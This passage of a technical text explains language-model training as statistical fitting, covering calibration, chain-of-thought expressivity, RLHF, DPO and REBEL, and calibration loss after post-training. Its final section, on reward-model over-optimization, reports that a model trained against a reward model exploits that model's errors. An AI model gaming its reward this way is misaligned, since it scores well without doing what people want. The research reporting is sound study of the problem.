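Almost every long context occurs only once, so a model can't reliably estimate next-token probabilities by counting what followed each context. It has to learn which contexts resemble each other, which the layers before the last one do by turning each context into features.

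### The last layer as logistic regression

Let h be the list of features that the lower layers compute for the final position. The last layer has a list of coefficients wₖ for each token k. It computes the score zₖ = wₖ · h and applies softmax to the scores. With only two possible outcomes, this reduces to a sigmoid of a linear function of h, which is ordinary logistic regression on h. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines the output of a transformer that accepts or rejects a text in this way.

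If token c comes next, the loss is log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z_c. Its derivative with respect to zₖ is pₖ − yₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability of token k, and yₖ is 1 if k = c and 0 otherwise. The gradient with respect to the coefficients wₖ is therefore (pₖ − yₖ)h, which has the same form as in the network with a single node.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, the context is "The cat sat on the", and h = (1, 2). The next token in the text is "sofa". The last column shows the probabilities after one training step on the coefficients, with a learning rate of 0.1.

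| Token | Coefficients | Score | Probability | Probability minus outcome | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.592 | 0.592 | 0.448 |
| sofa | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.359 | −0.641 | 0.504 |
| moon | (0, −0.5) | −1.0 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.048 |

The step moves the coefficients for "sofa" from (1, 0) to (1.064, 0.128), and the loss falls from 1.02 to 0.69. With the lower layers frozen, training would be multinomial logistic regression, which has a convex loss. In a transformer, gradient descent changes the features too. The gradient of the loss with respect to h is Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)wₖ, or (−0.345, 0.272), so the update to the lower layers raises the first feature and lowers the second for this context.

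As with the small networks, different coefficients can give the same predictions. Setting one category's coefficients to zero, as statisticians do, removes some of this freedom, but rotating h and the coefficients together still leaves the predictions unchanged.

### Why a well-fitted model should be calibrated

Suppose that "mat" really follows this context 60% of the time, "sofa" 30% and "moon" 10%. Writing qₖ for these true probabilities, the expected loss is

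−Σ qₖ log pₖ = −Σ qₖ log qₖ + Σ qₖ log(qₖ/pₖ).

The first term on the right is the entropy, here 0.898, which no model can reduce. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. It is 0.026 for the probabilities before the training step. Squared error splits in the same way, into noise and a term that is zero only for the regression function.

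A model that gave the true conditional probabilities would be calibrated, but calibration requires much less. A model that ignored the context and always gave each token its overall frequency would also be perfectly calibrated, but it could not write coherent text.

Real models never reach the true probabilities, but a related property of regression still applies to them. In a least-squares fit, the residuals are uncorrelated with every input column, because otherwise changing that column's coefficient would reduce the loss. In logistic regression, the average of (pₖ − yₖ)h is zero at the minimum. If one feature always equals 1, the average predicted probability of each token therefore matches its frequency in the training data. A deep network can adjust its predictions in many more ways, so if none of these adjustments can reduce the loss any further, many more averages of its predictions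 must match the training data.

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) distinguishes calibration on the next token from calibration on the answers to questions. According to the paper, base models are somewhat well calibrated in both senses. For a multiple-choice question the two are the same, since the answer is a single token such as A or B. For open questions they differ, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different texts with the same meaning.

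### Calibration on meanings

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measure a model's confidence in an open-ended answer by sampling 50 answers to the question and grouping them by meaning, using a second language model or a simple program. If 35 of the 50 mean "Paris", the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 70%. The model is calibrated if, among the questions with 70% confidence, it answers about 70% of them correctly.

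Pretraining never groups answers by meaning, so it isn't obvious that a base model should pass this test. A model would fail it if, for example, it were right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Multiplying the probability of every answer in the largest group by 0.64, then rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to 1, would lower its confidence on those questions to 60% and its average loss per answer by 0.023. The researchers prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind, with a size that depends only on the confidence, can reduce its loss.

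They then assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Earlier work has proved only weaker versions of this assumption.

A language model has to make this adjustment one token at a time. In the example, it would multiply the probability of each possible next token by 1 − 0.36g and rescale, where g is the probability that an answer continuing with that token will end up in the largest group. A token that always leads to "Paris" gets a factor of 0.64, and one that never does gets a factor of 1. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can do this if it has the values of g and the model's initial confidence. The model therefore needs some estimate of what it will answer before it has written anything, which is plausible for the capital of France but much less so for a long calculation.

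More than 650 experiments tested these ideas on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral, Llama and other models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition maths), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (facts chosen to be hard for language models). Each prompt contained five example questions with answers. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for maths, after step-by-step reasoning.

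Nearly all the base models, including some with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly. The table gives the calibration error, roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, for three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2.

| Model and answer style | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
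| Base, reasoning | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Post-trained, short answer | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Post-trained, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Post-trained, reasoning | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

With reasoning, the base models became underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer among the 50 samples was almost always correct, but often far fewer than 50 samples gave it. Post-trained models were usually overconfident, although with reasoning they were underconfident on GSM8K. The theory does not guarantee that post-trained models are calibrated if their training did not use cross-entropy, and a Mistral model tuned on preferences was less well calibrated than one trained only to imitate demonstrations.

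The errors near 0.95 are somewhat suspect, because they require a model to give almost the same answer every time and almost always be wrong. Qwen models sometimes reasoned at length even when the prompt asked for a single word. The researchers discarded these long answers, so the remaining ones may be unrepresentative.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly by using LoRA to train five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the original model's answers from a GSM8K question alone. Where this prediction was hard, the original model was also poorly calibrated. But the hard cases were the ones with reasoning, plus the smallest model answering in sentences. The 15 results mostly repeat the contrast between reasoning and direct answers, so they are weaker evidence than 15 independent tests would be.

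Among base models that answered directly, the more accurate ones were no better calibrated. This fits the regression account, in which a model can be calibrated without being accurate. The account can also explain why image classifiers are sometimes badly overconfident. Engineers often keep training a classifier after its loss on new data starts to rise, because its accuracy is still improving, but they usually stop training a language model before that point.

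This kind of calibration is relative to the model's training text. TruthfulQA, for example, is a set of questions about common misconceptions. A base model that repeated each misconception as often as people write it would fit its training text well but still assign high probability to false answers, so the researchers do not expect base models to be calibrated on these questions.

### Fitting a model or teaching a skill

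Boaz Barak accepts that the mathematics and code of deep learning match those of fitting a statistical model, but he argues in *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* that the results look more like those of teaching a student mathematics through exercises. He makes several comparisons to support this, and some have held up better than others.

The best-supported difference between neural networks and regression models is that what a network learns can be reused. A regression estimates one quantity, but a network can learn features that help with other tasks, much as a student who practises derivatives develops ways of thinking that help with other problems. For example, engineers can train a network on unlabelled images, then use labelled images to fit a linear classifier to its features. The second stage is ordinary regression, and most of the achievement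 lies in the features. Barak and his co-authors also joined the early layers of a network trained without labels to the late layers of one trained with them, and performance hardly suffered, because the two objectives had produced similar features. Regression on fixed features has no counterpart to this, since it doesn't learn features.

Barak's second comparison concerns mixed data. If some data points follow y = f₀(x) and others y = f₁(x), a statistician will find it harder to estimate either function. A student who practises algebra as well as calculus doesn't get worse at calculus, and language models benefit from varied text. This difference is smaller than it seems, because the statistician's difficulty comes from not being able to tell from x which function produced a point. A few lines of text are usually enough to tell whether the source is a novel or a computer program, so the source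 is effectively part of x. Variety can also hurt, as Letey and colleagues found that more training tasks sometimes increased a transformer's error on test tasks of a different kind.

He also contrasts the diminishing returns of statistics, where halving an error often takes four times as much data, with the moment when a concept "clicks" for a student. His example is PaLM, a Google language model from 2022 that improved abruptly on some benchmarks as its size increased, though he notes that the graphs contain only three sizes. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2023 that many reported jumps disappear with measures that give partial credit, which suggests that these jumps come from the way researchers measure progress. For example, if an answer needs ten correct tokens in a row, raising accuracy per token from 80% to 95% raises the score from 11% to 60%. The modular addition model is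 a mixed case, because its test accuracy did rise suddenly, but its algorithm had already been developing for thousands of passes.

Barak then observes that the choice of penalty or data set can greatly change a statistical fit, while different reasonable losses tend to produce networks of similar ability. Even if their abilities are similar, the probabilities these networks assign are not. Nakkiran and colleagues found large differences in calibration between models trained with cross-entropy and models trained in other ways.

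Barak's remaining comparisons are less decisive. Some images are hard for almost every network, just as some exercises are hard for almost every student, but Barak grants that a statistical mixture could produce the same pattern. He also cites a logbook from Meta, where engineers training a large model changed the optimization algorithm partway through and considered replacing the activation function. Such changes would be unusual when computing a well-defined estimator, which supports the conclusion that no known estimator describes the finished model. However, the training objective stayed the same throughout.

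### Equal loss, different behaviour

Even a perfect fit to the distribution of text would not determine how a model responds to prompts outside that distribution. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this with an artificial language in which every text, such as "aabb", follows two rules. The first is that the numbers of a's and b's match, and the second is that no a follows a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the training or test data. A model could still follow the first rule by completing the prompt to "abaabb".

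Whether a model does this has no effect on its expected loss, because each context contributes to that loss in proportion to its probability, and the probability of "abaa" is zero. The researchers trained a transformer on the language and found that it completed such prompts according to the first rule 43.7% of the time, compared with zero before training. They then trained two more models with additional data, chosen to encourage the rule in one and discourage it in the other. All three had the same, minimal test loss but followed the rule at very different rates.

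Ordinary regression is also unreliable outside the range of its data. Two curves that predict the same rents for flats of 45 to 78 square metres can predict very different rents at 200, and no amount of data from the original range will show which is right. A cautious statistician avoids such predictions, but users of language models can hardly do so because they constantly write prompts unlike any existing text.

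Most unusual prompts have a nonzero probability, but it is so small that errors on them barely affect a model's average loss. If the loss is 5 higher than it should be on one context in a million, the average rises by only 0.000005. Reizinger and colleagues apply this to in-context learning. They start with a text distribution for which others had proved that a perfectly fitted model learns from examples in its prompt. They then construct a second distribution, arbitrarily close to the first in KL divergence, whose most likely answer to a sufficiently long prompt of examples is wrong.

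Models that compute the same function can also respond differently to further training, as the two-weight network did when it started from different weights. Reizinger and colleagues cite a study in which language models with the same pretraining loss differed by 10% in accuracy after fine-tuning.

These proofs and demonstrations show what can happen, and the mathematical constructions are not trained models. Trained transformers do learn from prompts, and the one in the experiment followed the rule far more often than an untrained one. Something besides the loss must therefore favour useful solutions, as gradient descent favours the minimum-norm solution in linear regression. Nobody has a comparable formula for the solution that training a language model will produce.

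### Generation as repeated application

A regression model fitted to rents makes one prediction for each flat, whereas a language model generates text by applying the same function repeatedly, with its earlier predictions included in the input. Statisticians forecast time series in a similar way when they use tomorrow's forecast to predict the day after.

Errors can accumulate when a language model generates text. During pretraining, every context is real text, but during generation the context increasingly consists of the model's own output. A wrong token may lead to contexts that were rare in training, where a low average loss doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. Good calibration doesn't prevent this. A model that correctly assigns a 1% probability to bad continuations at each step will sample one in about 1% of steps. If a single mistake ruined the result, the chance of completing 500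 steps without one would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) includes an early example of such a decline. Codex, a programming model that OpenAI introduced in 2021, had to write programs that chained simple text operations. Its success rate fell by a factor of two to three with each additional operation. At that rate, five more operations would reduce it by a factor of at least 32.

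The calculation assumes that mistakes are permanent, but a model can correct a mistake in later tokens. If it corrected 90% of its mistakes, the chance of completing 500 steps would rise from 0.7% to 61%. Current models can carry out much longer chains of steps than Codex could. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that longer chains of reasoning are associated with lower accuracy in maths and science. But models also tend to write more on harder questions, so this does not show that length causes the errors.

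### What chain-of-thought adds to computing power

Applying a model repeatedly also lets it compute things that it could not compute in one step. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes intermediate tokens before its answer. Without them, the transformer's fixed number of layers limits its sequential computation, and a longer prompt adds only parallel computation.

Theorists express this limit with circuits. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve, using gates that may count votes among any number of inputs. P is the much broader class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input length, n. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) and the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta give these results:

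| Intermediate tokens | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | everything a simple computer can do in about n steps, and nothing that takes much more than n² |
| Any power of n | exactly the problems in P |

In the proofs for the last two rows, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each generated token records one of the machine's steps, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To work out the next step, the transformer adds up the moves to find the machine's current position, attends to the token that records the last write there, and reads the symbol from that token. Each step takes only one pass through the layers, so a longer chain allows a longer computation.

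Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that raising any reasonable limit of at least n chain-of-thought steps to a slightly higher power lets transformers solve additional problems. For example, transformers can solve some problems in n¹·⁰¹ steps that no transformer can solve in a fixed multiple of n steps. The proof relies on a classical theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time.

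The advantage over a single pass depends partly on the assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than P. Nearly all theorists believe this, but Kolaitis and Sengupta noted in August 2026 that it was still unproved. The positive results also use a simplified form of attention, and they show only that suitable weights exist, not that pretraining finds them.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a trained model can do without its chain of thought. One of its tasks resembles following five cups through a long series of shuffles, where each shuffle is one of 60 rearrangements and the answer is the final order. A model with a chain can write down the order after each shuffle. Under the standard assumption about TC⁰, no transformer without a chain can do better than guessing, which is right 1 time in 60, once the series is long enough. Small transformers trained to write the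 chain solved the task at every length tested, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain.

The same researchers erased the chains of thought of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on the MATH-500 and AIME maths problems. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling a chain's sentences did not reduce accuracy, since the answer was still readable, but shuffling its tokens reduced accuracy as much as erasing the chain. Nobody knows the best possible accuracy without a chain on these problems, and a model that has learned to answer after reasoning may do worse without it than a model trained to answer directly. The drop may therefore overstate how much the problems require a chain, though it does show how much these models rely on theirs.

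This also helps explain why reasoning disturbed calibration in the base models. On a task like the cups, a single pass cannot predict the answer the model will reach after a long chain of reasoning, so the model lacks the early estimate of its own answer that the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues requires. The probabilities of the individual tokens in the chain can still be well calibrated.

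## Language models tuned on human preferences

A base model repeats common misconceptions about as often as people write them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) points out that developers want a model to know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but not to state it as true in half of its answers on the subject. Developers therefore have to move the model away from the distribution it learned in pretraining.

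Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to tune a language model on human preferences. The language model first learns to imitate answers that people wrote. A second model then learns which answers people prefer, and finally the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. The first two stages are regressions, but the last has no target to regress on, and it changes what the language model's probabilities mean.

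### Imitating demonstrations

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A team of 40 contractors wrote answers to prompts, many of them submitted by users of an earlier model. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the answers to about 13,000 prompts.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations is regression in the same sense as pretraining, because the demonstration supplies the correct token at every position and the loss is cross-entropy. Only the population has changed, so the model now estimates what a contractor would write in reply to a prompt instead of what comes next in a web page.

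### Fitting the reward model

People find it easier to compare answers than to write good ones. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, and the researchers used the pairs to train a reward model, a transformer whose last layer outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y.

The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, turns two rewards into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

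P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ is the sigmoid function. The loss for a pair is −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the reward of the answer the person preferred and r_l that of the other. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, the model gives it a 73% chance of being the favourite. The loss is 0.31 if the person agrees and 1.31 if not.

Training a reward model on people's choices between two answers is logistic regression on reward differences. If the last layer computes the reward r = w · h from features h, then r₁ − r₂ = w · (h₁ − h₂). The inputs to the regression are therefore the differences between the two answers' features, and there is no constant term. The regression function is the share of people who prefer the first answer.

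Adding the same number to the rewards of all answers to a prompt leaves the differences between those rewards unchanged, so the preference data cannot determine that number. A reward of 2 therefore means nothing on its own, and rewards for different prompts are not comparable.

The Bradley–Terry formula can also be wrong. Suppose three people rank answers A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle, and the best fit gives all three answers the same reward. Disagreement is common in practice. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on about 72% of comparisons.

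### Maximizing reward

For the last stage, Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts with no human answers or rankings. The language model wrote an answer to each prompt and the reward model scored it. A reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The objective for a prompt is to maximize

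E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy, the language model in training, and π_ref is the model as it was after imitation. The reward is averaged over answers that π itself generates. The second term penalizes moving away from π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the model continues the earlier context "The cat sat on the" with "mat" 60% of the time, "sofa" 30% and "moon" 10%, as people do. The labellers like imaginative endings, so the reward model scores "mat" 0, "sofa" 1 and "moon" 2. The average reward is 0.5.

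In next-token training, the update to each token's score is proportional to yₖ − pₖ, the outcome minus the predicted probability. The gradient of the average reward is πₖ(rₖ − 0.5), or −0.3 for "mat" and 0.15 for each of the others. It contains no outcome yₖ because nobody has supplied a correct ending. The training examples also change as the model changes, whereas the rent regression used the same six flats throughout.

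The objective has an exact solution. Define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore the original distribution multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled. For the three endings, it gives these probabilities:

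| Ending | Reward | Before tuning | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.002 |
| sofa | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| moon | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Average reward | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 1.94 |
| Entropy | | 0.90 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

People write "moon" 10% of the time, but the tuned model with β = 0.5 writes it 66% of the time. Its probabilities no longer estimate how often people write each ending, and its cross-entropy on human text rises from 0.90 to 2.01.

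Confidence about facts can change in the same way, even with a perfect judge. Suppose a calibrated model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. Over many such questions, the answers earn average rewards of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With β = 0.1, the best policy gives the leading answer 97% of the time, although that answer is still right only 60% of the time. Training with cross-entropy would have kept the leading answer's probability at 60%.

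Most users don't see these probabilities, and they like the tuned models' answers. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the same GPT-3. Tuning reduced performance on some standard language tasks, but Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary next-token training into the last stage, which amounts to restoring a regression objective.

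### A Bayesian interpretation

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that the formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. Without the penalty, the best policy would write "moon" every time. They argue that RLHF works because of the penalty. Maximizing reward alone tends to produce repetitive text, while methods that fit a model to a target distribution without maximizing any reward give results comparable to RLHF. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof to simulate reinforcement learning for models whose weights are not available.

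Under the Bayesian interpretation, the tuned model again estimates real frequencies if exp(r/β) is proportional to the probability that a reader approves of an ending. By Bayes' rule, π* is then the distribution of endings that people write and readers approve of. Readers would have to approve of "moon" 7.4 times as often as "mat" with β = 1, and about 55 times as often with β = 0.5. But developers choose β to make the model work well, not to match approval rates. Because the formula holds for any reward and any β, the posterior need not describe anything outside the model.

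Korbak and colleagues also point out that supervised training minimizes KL(data ‖ model), whereas RLHF minimizes KL(model ‖ π*). Suppose two answers should each have a probability of 0.5, but the model always gives the first. The supervised loss is then infinite, because the data contain an answer to which the model assigns zero probability. The RLHF divergence is only 0.69, because it averages over the model's own outputs, which never include the second answer.

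### DPO and REBEL

Rafailov and colleagues replaced the reward model and the reinforcement learning with a single regression. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the formula for the reward in terms of the best policy, r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Z would be impractical to compute, but it cancels in the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt.

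The table confirms this for β = 1. The probability of "sofa" rises from 0.30 to 0.38, a change of 0.23 in its logarithm, while the logarithm for "mat" falls by 0.77. The two changes differ by 1, which is the difference in reward. Putting log-ratios in place of rewards in the Bradley–Terry loss gives

−log σ(β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))).

DPO minimizes this loss on a fixed set of human comparisons, so it has a regression objective, but it predicts which of two answers a person preferred, not the next token. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the fit is perfect, DPO reaches the same π* as RLHF, which gives "moon" a probability of 0.66 when β = 0.5. A regression objective therefore does not guarantee that a language model's text probabilities match those of human text.

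DPO can also have the same problem as logistic regression on perfectly separated data, where no finite weights minimize the loss. A model with billions of weights can usually get every training comparison right, and after that it can lower the DPO loss only by making the log-ratios more extreme.

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, turn reinforcement learning into a series of least-squares problems. In each round, the current policy πₜ writes an answer y to each prompt. A second answer, y′, comes from the same policy or from an existing data set, and a reward model scores both. The next policy minimizes the sum of

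[ (1/η)(log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) − log(π(y′)/πₜ(y′))) − (r(y) − r(y′)) ]².

The regression target in REBEL is the difference in reward, and η acts as a learning rate. Natural policy gradient, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, corresponds to one approximate step toward solving this regression. In the paper's experiments, REBEL matched or beat PPO and DPO at summarizing text, and it is simpler than PPO.

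The exact solution is πₜ multiplied by exp(ηr) and rescaled to sum to 1. With η = 1, the three endings have probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 after the first round, and 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66 after the second. Further rounds would bring the probability of "moon" closer to 1. Each round is a regression with a definite answer, but it starts from the previous round's policy, so the series does not converge on a property of the original data.

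### When reinforcement learning and maximum likelihood agree

Under ideal conditions, using a reward model and reinforcement learning has no advantage over DPO, which can reach the same optimum directly. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, begin by proving that RLHF and direct maximum likelihood give the same policy if the reward models and the policies can represent the same set of reward functions and optimization is exact. The text that the model writes during training adds no information about human preferences, because a reward model fitted to the same comparisons scores that text.

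In practice, however, training on newly written text usually works better. The researchers compared the two methods by training Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarize Reddit posts. Both methods used DPO with the same settings, so only the data differed. Offline training used the human comparisons directly. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO treated the best and worst as a new comparison. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online method's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. Online training also improved a policy that had already been through offline DPO, without any new human data.

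They then tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training hardly helped, so its advantage did not come simply from more examples. Online training still improved the DPO policy when all the comparisons came from a single model, so varied data was not essential either. But an ordinary reward model predicted held-out preferences better than a policy used as a reward model, as in DPO, although both started from the same model and used the same data.

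One explanation for why reinforcement learning helps is that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. In a maze, a few examples are enough to teach a model that paths should reach the exit without crossing walls, whereas learning the best policy directly requires examples of the right direction at every junction. A regression can therefore estimate the judging function from less data, and reinforcement learning then finds the policy that this function implies.

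If online training has an advantage because judging a summary is easier than writing one, the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier. Two experiments tested this. In the first, summaries were only two words long, and online training raised the win rate by at most about 1 point. The second used ROUGE-L as the judge, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. Judging this way requires the human-written summary, and a model that had it could just copy it, so judging is no easier than writing. Online training brought no improvement in this case.

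These results support the explanation, but both tests changed more than the relative difficulty of judging and writing. Two-word summaries, for example, leave little room for one method to beat another. The explanation also predicts that the advantage will disappear with enough human data, but it stayed roughly constant across all the amounts the researchers tried. They suggest that even their full data set was much too small for the advantage to disappear.

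### Calibration after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides the best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration. On multiple-choice questions, calibration error rose from 0.007 in the base model to 0.074 in the post-trained model. Accuracy barely changed, with an average score on multiple-choice exams of 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after.

Later model reports have stopped including calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found none in the reports for nine more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the current evidence therefore comes from smaller open models.

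In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. They defined a model's confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. This measure depends on the answer's exact wording, unlike the one Nakkiran and colleagues used. The last two columns give the error rate among answers with at least 95% confidence, calculated from the paper's counts.

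| Model | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned | Confident but wrong, base | Confident but wrong, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

A calibrated model should be wrong on at most 5% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence or more. All the base models meet this standard and none of the tuned ones do. Huang and colleagues emphasize that the number of confident errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35. The number rose partly because the tuned models gave two to four times as many confident answers, right or wrong.

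The exact figures are uncertain. In the main results, tuning lowers accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points, but in an appendix table covering four of these models, tuning raises it. Calibration gets much worse in both sets of results.

### Imitation, preference tuning and chat format

Post-training changes several things at once. Huang and colleagues followed one model family, Tülu 3, from LLaMA-3.1-8B through the published checkpoints for each stage. Entropy here measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens of the answer.

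| Stage | Confident errors | Confident but wrong | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4.1% | 3.63 |
| Imitation | 258 | 8.1% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 621 | 11.6% | 2.15 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 852 | 13.5% | 1.94 |

Calibration worsened at every stage, and imitation worsened it about as much as DPO did. Answers stayed about three tokens long, which makes the stages easy to compare. In a second model family, the imitation model answered in full sentences, and its confident errors fell from 186 to 13. Full sentences contain many words that could have been different, so their average token probability rarely reaches 95%.

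Other studies reach different conclusions about which stage of tuning harms calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that imitation did significant damage and that RLHF afterwards did little more. However, Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of two Mistral models suggests that preference tuning does further harm.

The damage that imitation does to calibration is surprising, since imitation training uses cross-entropy. Huang and colleagues attribute it to training on a single correct token, which they say forces the model to concentrate its probabilities. This can't be the whole explanation, because pretraining also uses a single correct token at each position and produces well-calibrated models. More likely causes are repeated passes over a small data set and demonstrations that differ from the test questions. The 2023 study found that poorly distributed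 synthetic data made calibration worse, which fits the second cause.

Another problem with preference tuning is that its loss keeps rewarding larger differences between answers. When Huang and colleagues trained a Mistral model with DPO for ten passes over the same comparisons, its calibration error rose from 0.282 after the first pass to 0.410 after the last, and its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. When they capped the difference that the loss rewards, accuracy stayed at 47.6% and confident errors fell slightly, but the calibration error still rose to 0.363.

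The chat format, which marks each message as coming from the user or the assistant, also affects calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six models on multiple-choice questions. The average calibration error was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the tuned models without the chat format, and 0.220 with it. The format accounted for only about a sixth of the total increase.

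The chat format had a much larger effect on the open questions used by Huang and colleagues. LLaMA-3-8B made 18 confident errors as a base model, 108 after tuning without the chat format, and 637 with it. By these counts, the format accounts for 85% of the increase for this model, 66% for Qwen3-8B and 49% for Mistral-7B, although Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the weights explain most of the overconfidence. Multiple-choice questions may hide the effect because the answer is a single letter in any format.

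Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, found that a Llama 2 chat model was more sensitive to how a question was phrased than its base model was. Sampling answers to several paraphrases of a question gave a better indication of which answers were right than asking the same question repeatedly.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether tuned models assign more confidence to an answer when it appears to be their own. They showed each model a question and a possible answer, placed in either the assistant's message or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Confidence averaged 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's message, depending on how the models expressed their confidence. The differences were much smaller for Llama 3.1 70B, at 2 to 11 points.

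The researchers used all four options for every question, so the models had not written these answers. The results therefore show that the assistant label itself raises confidence, even though an estimate of whether an answer is true should not depend on who gave it. Moving the answer into the user's message lowered the calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, with no further training.

Developers can also repair calibration after tuning. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compares three remedies for models tuned with DPO, and all three improved calibration. One of them, temperature scaling, divides all the model's scores by a single number. Developers usually choose that number by minimizing cross-entropy on questions with known answers, which in effect fits a one-parameter logistic regression to the finished model's scores.

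### Over-optimization

A reward model is an estimate of what people want, and a language model trained to score well on it can exploit its errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of the pairs to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and scored their answers with the gold model.

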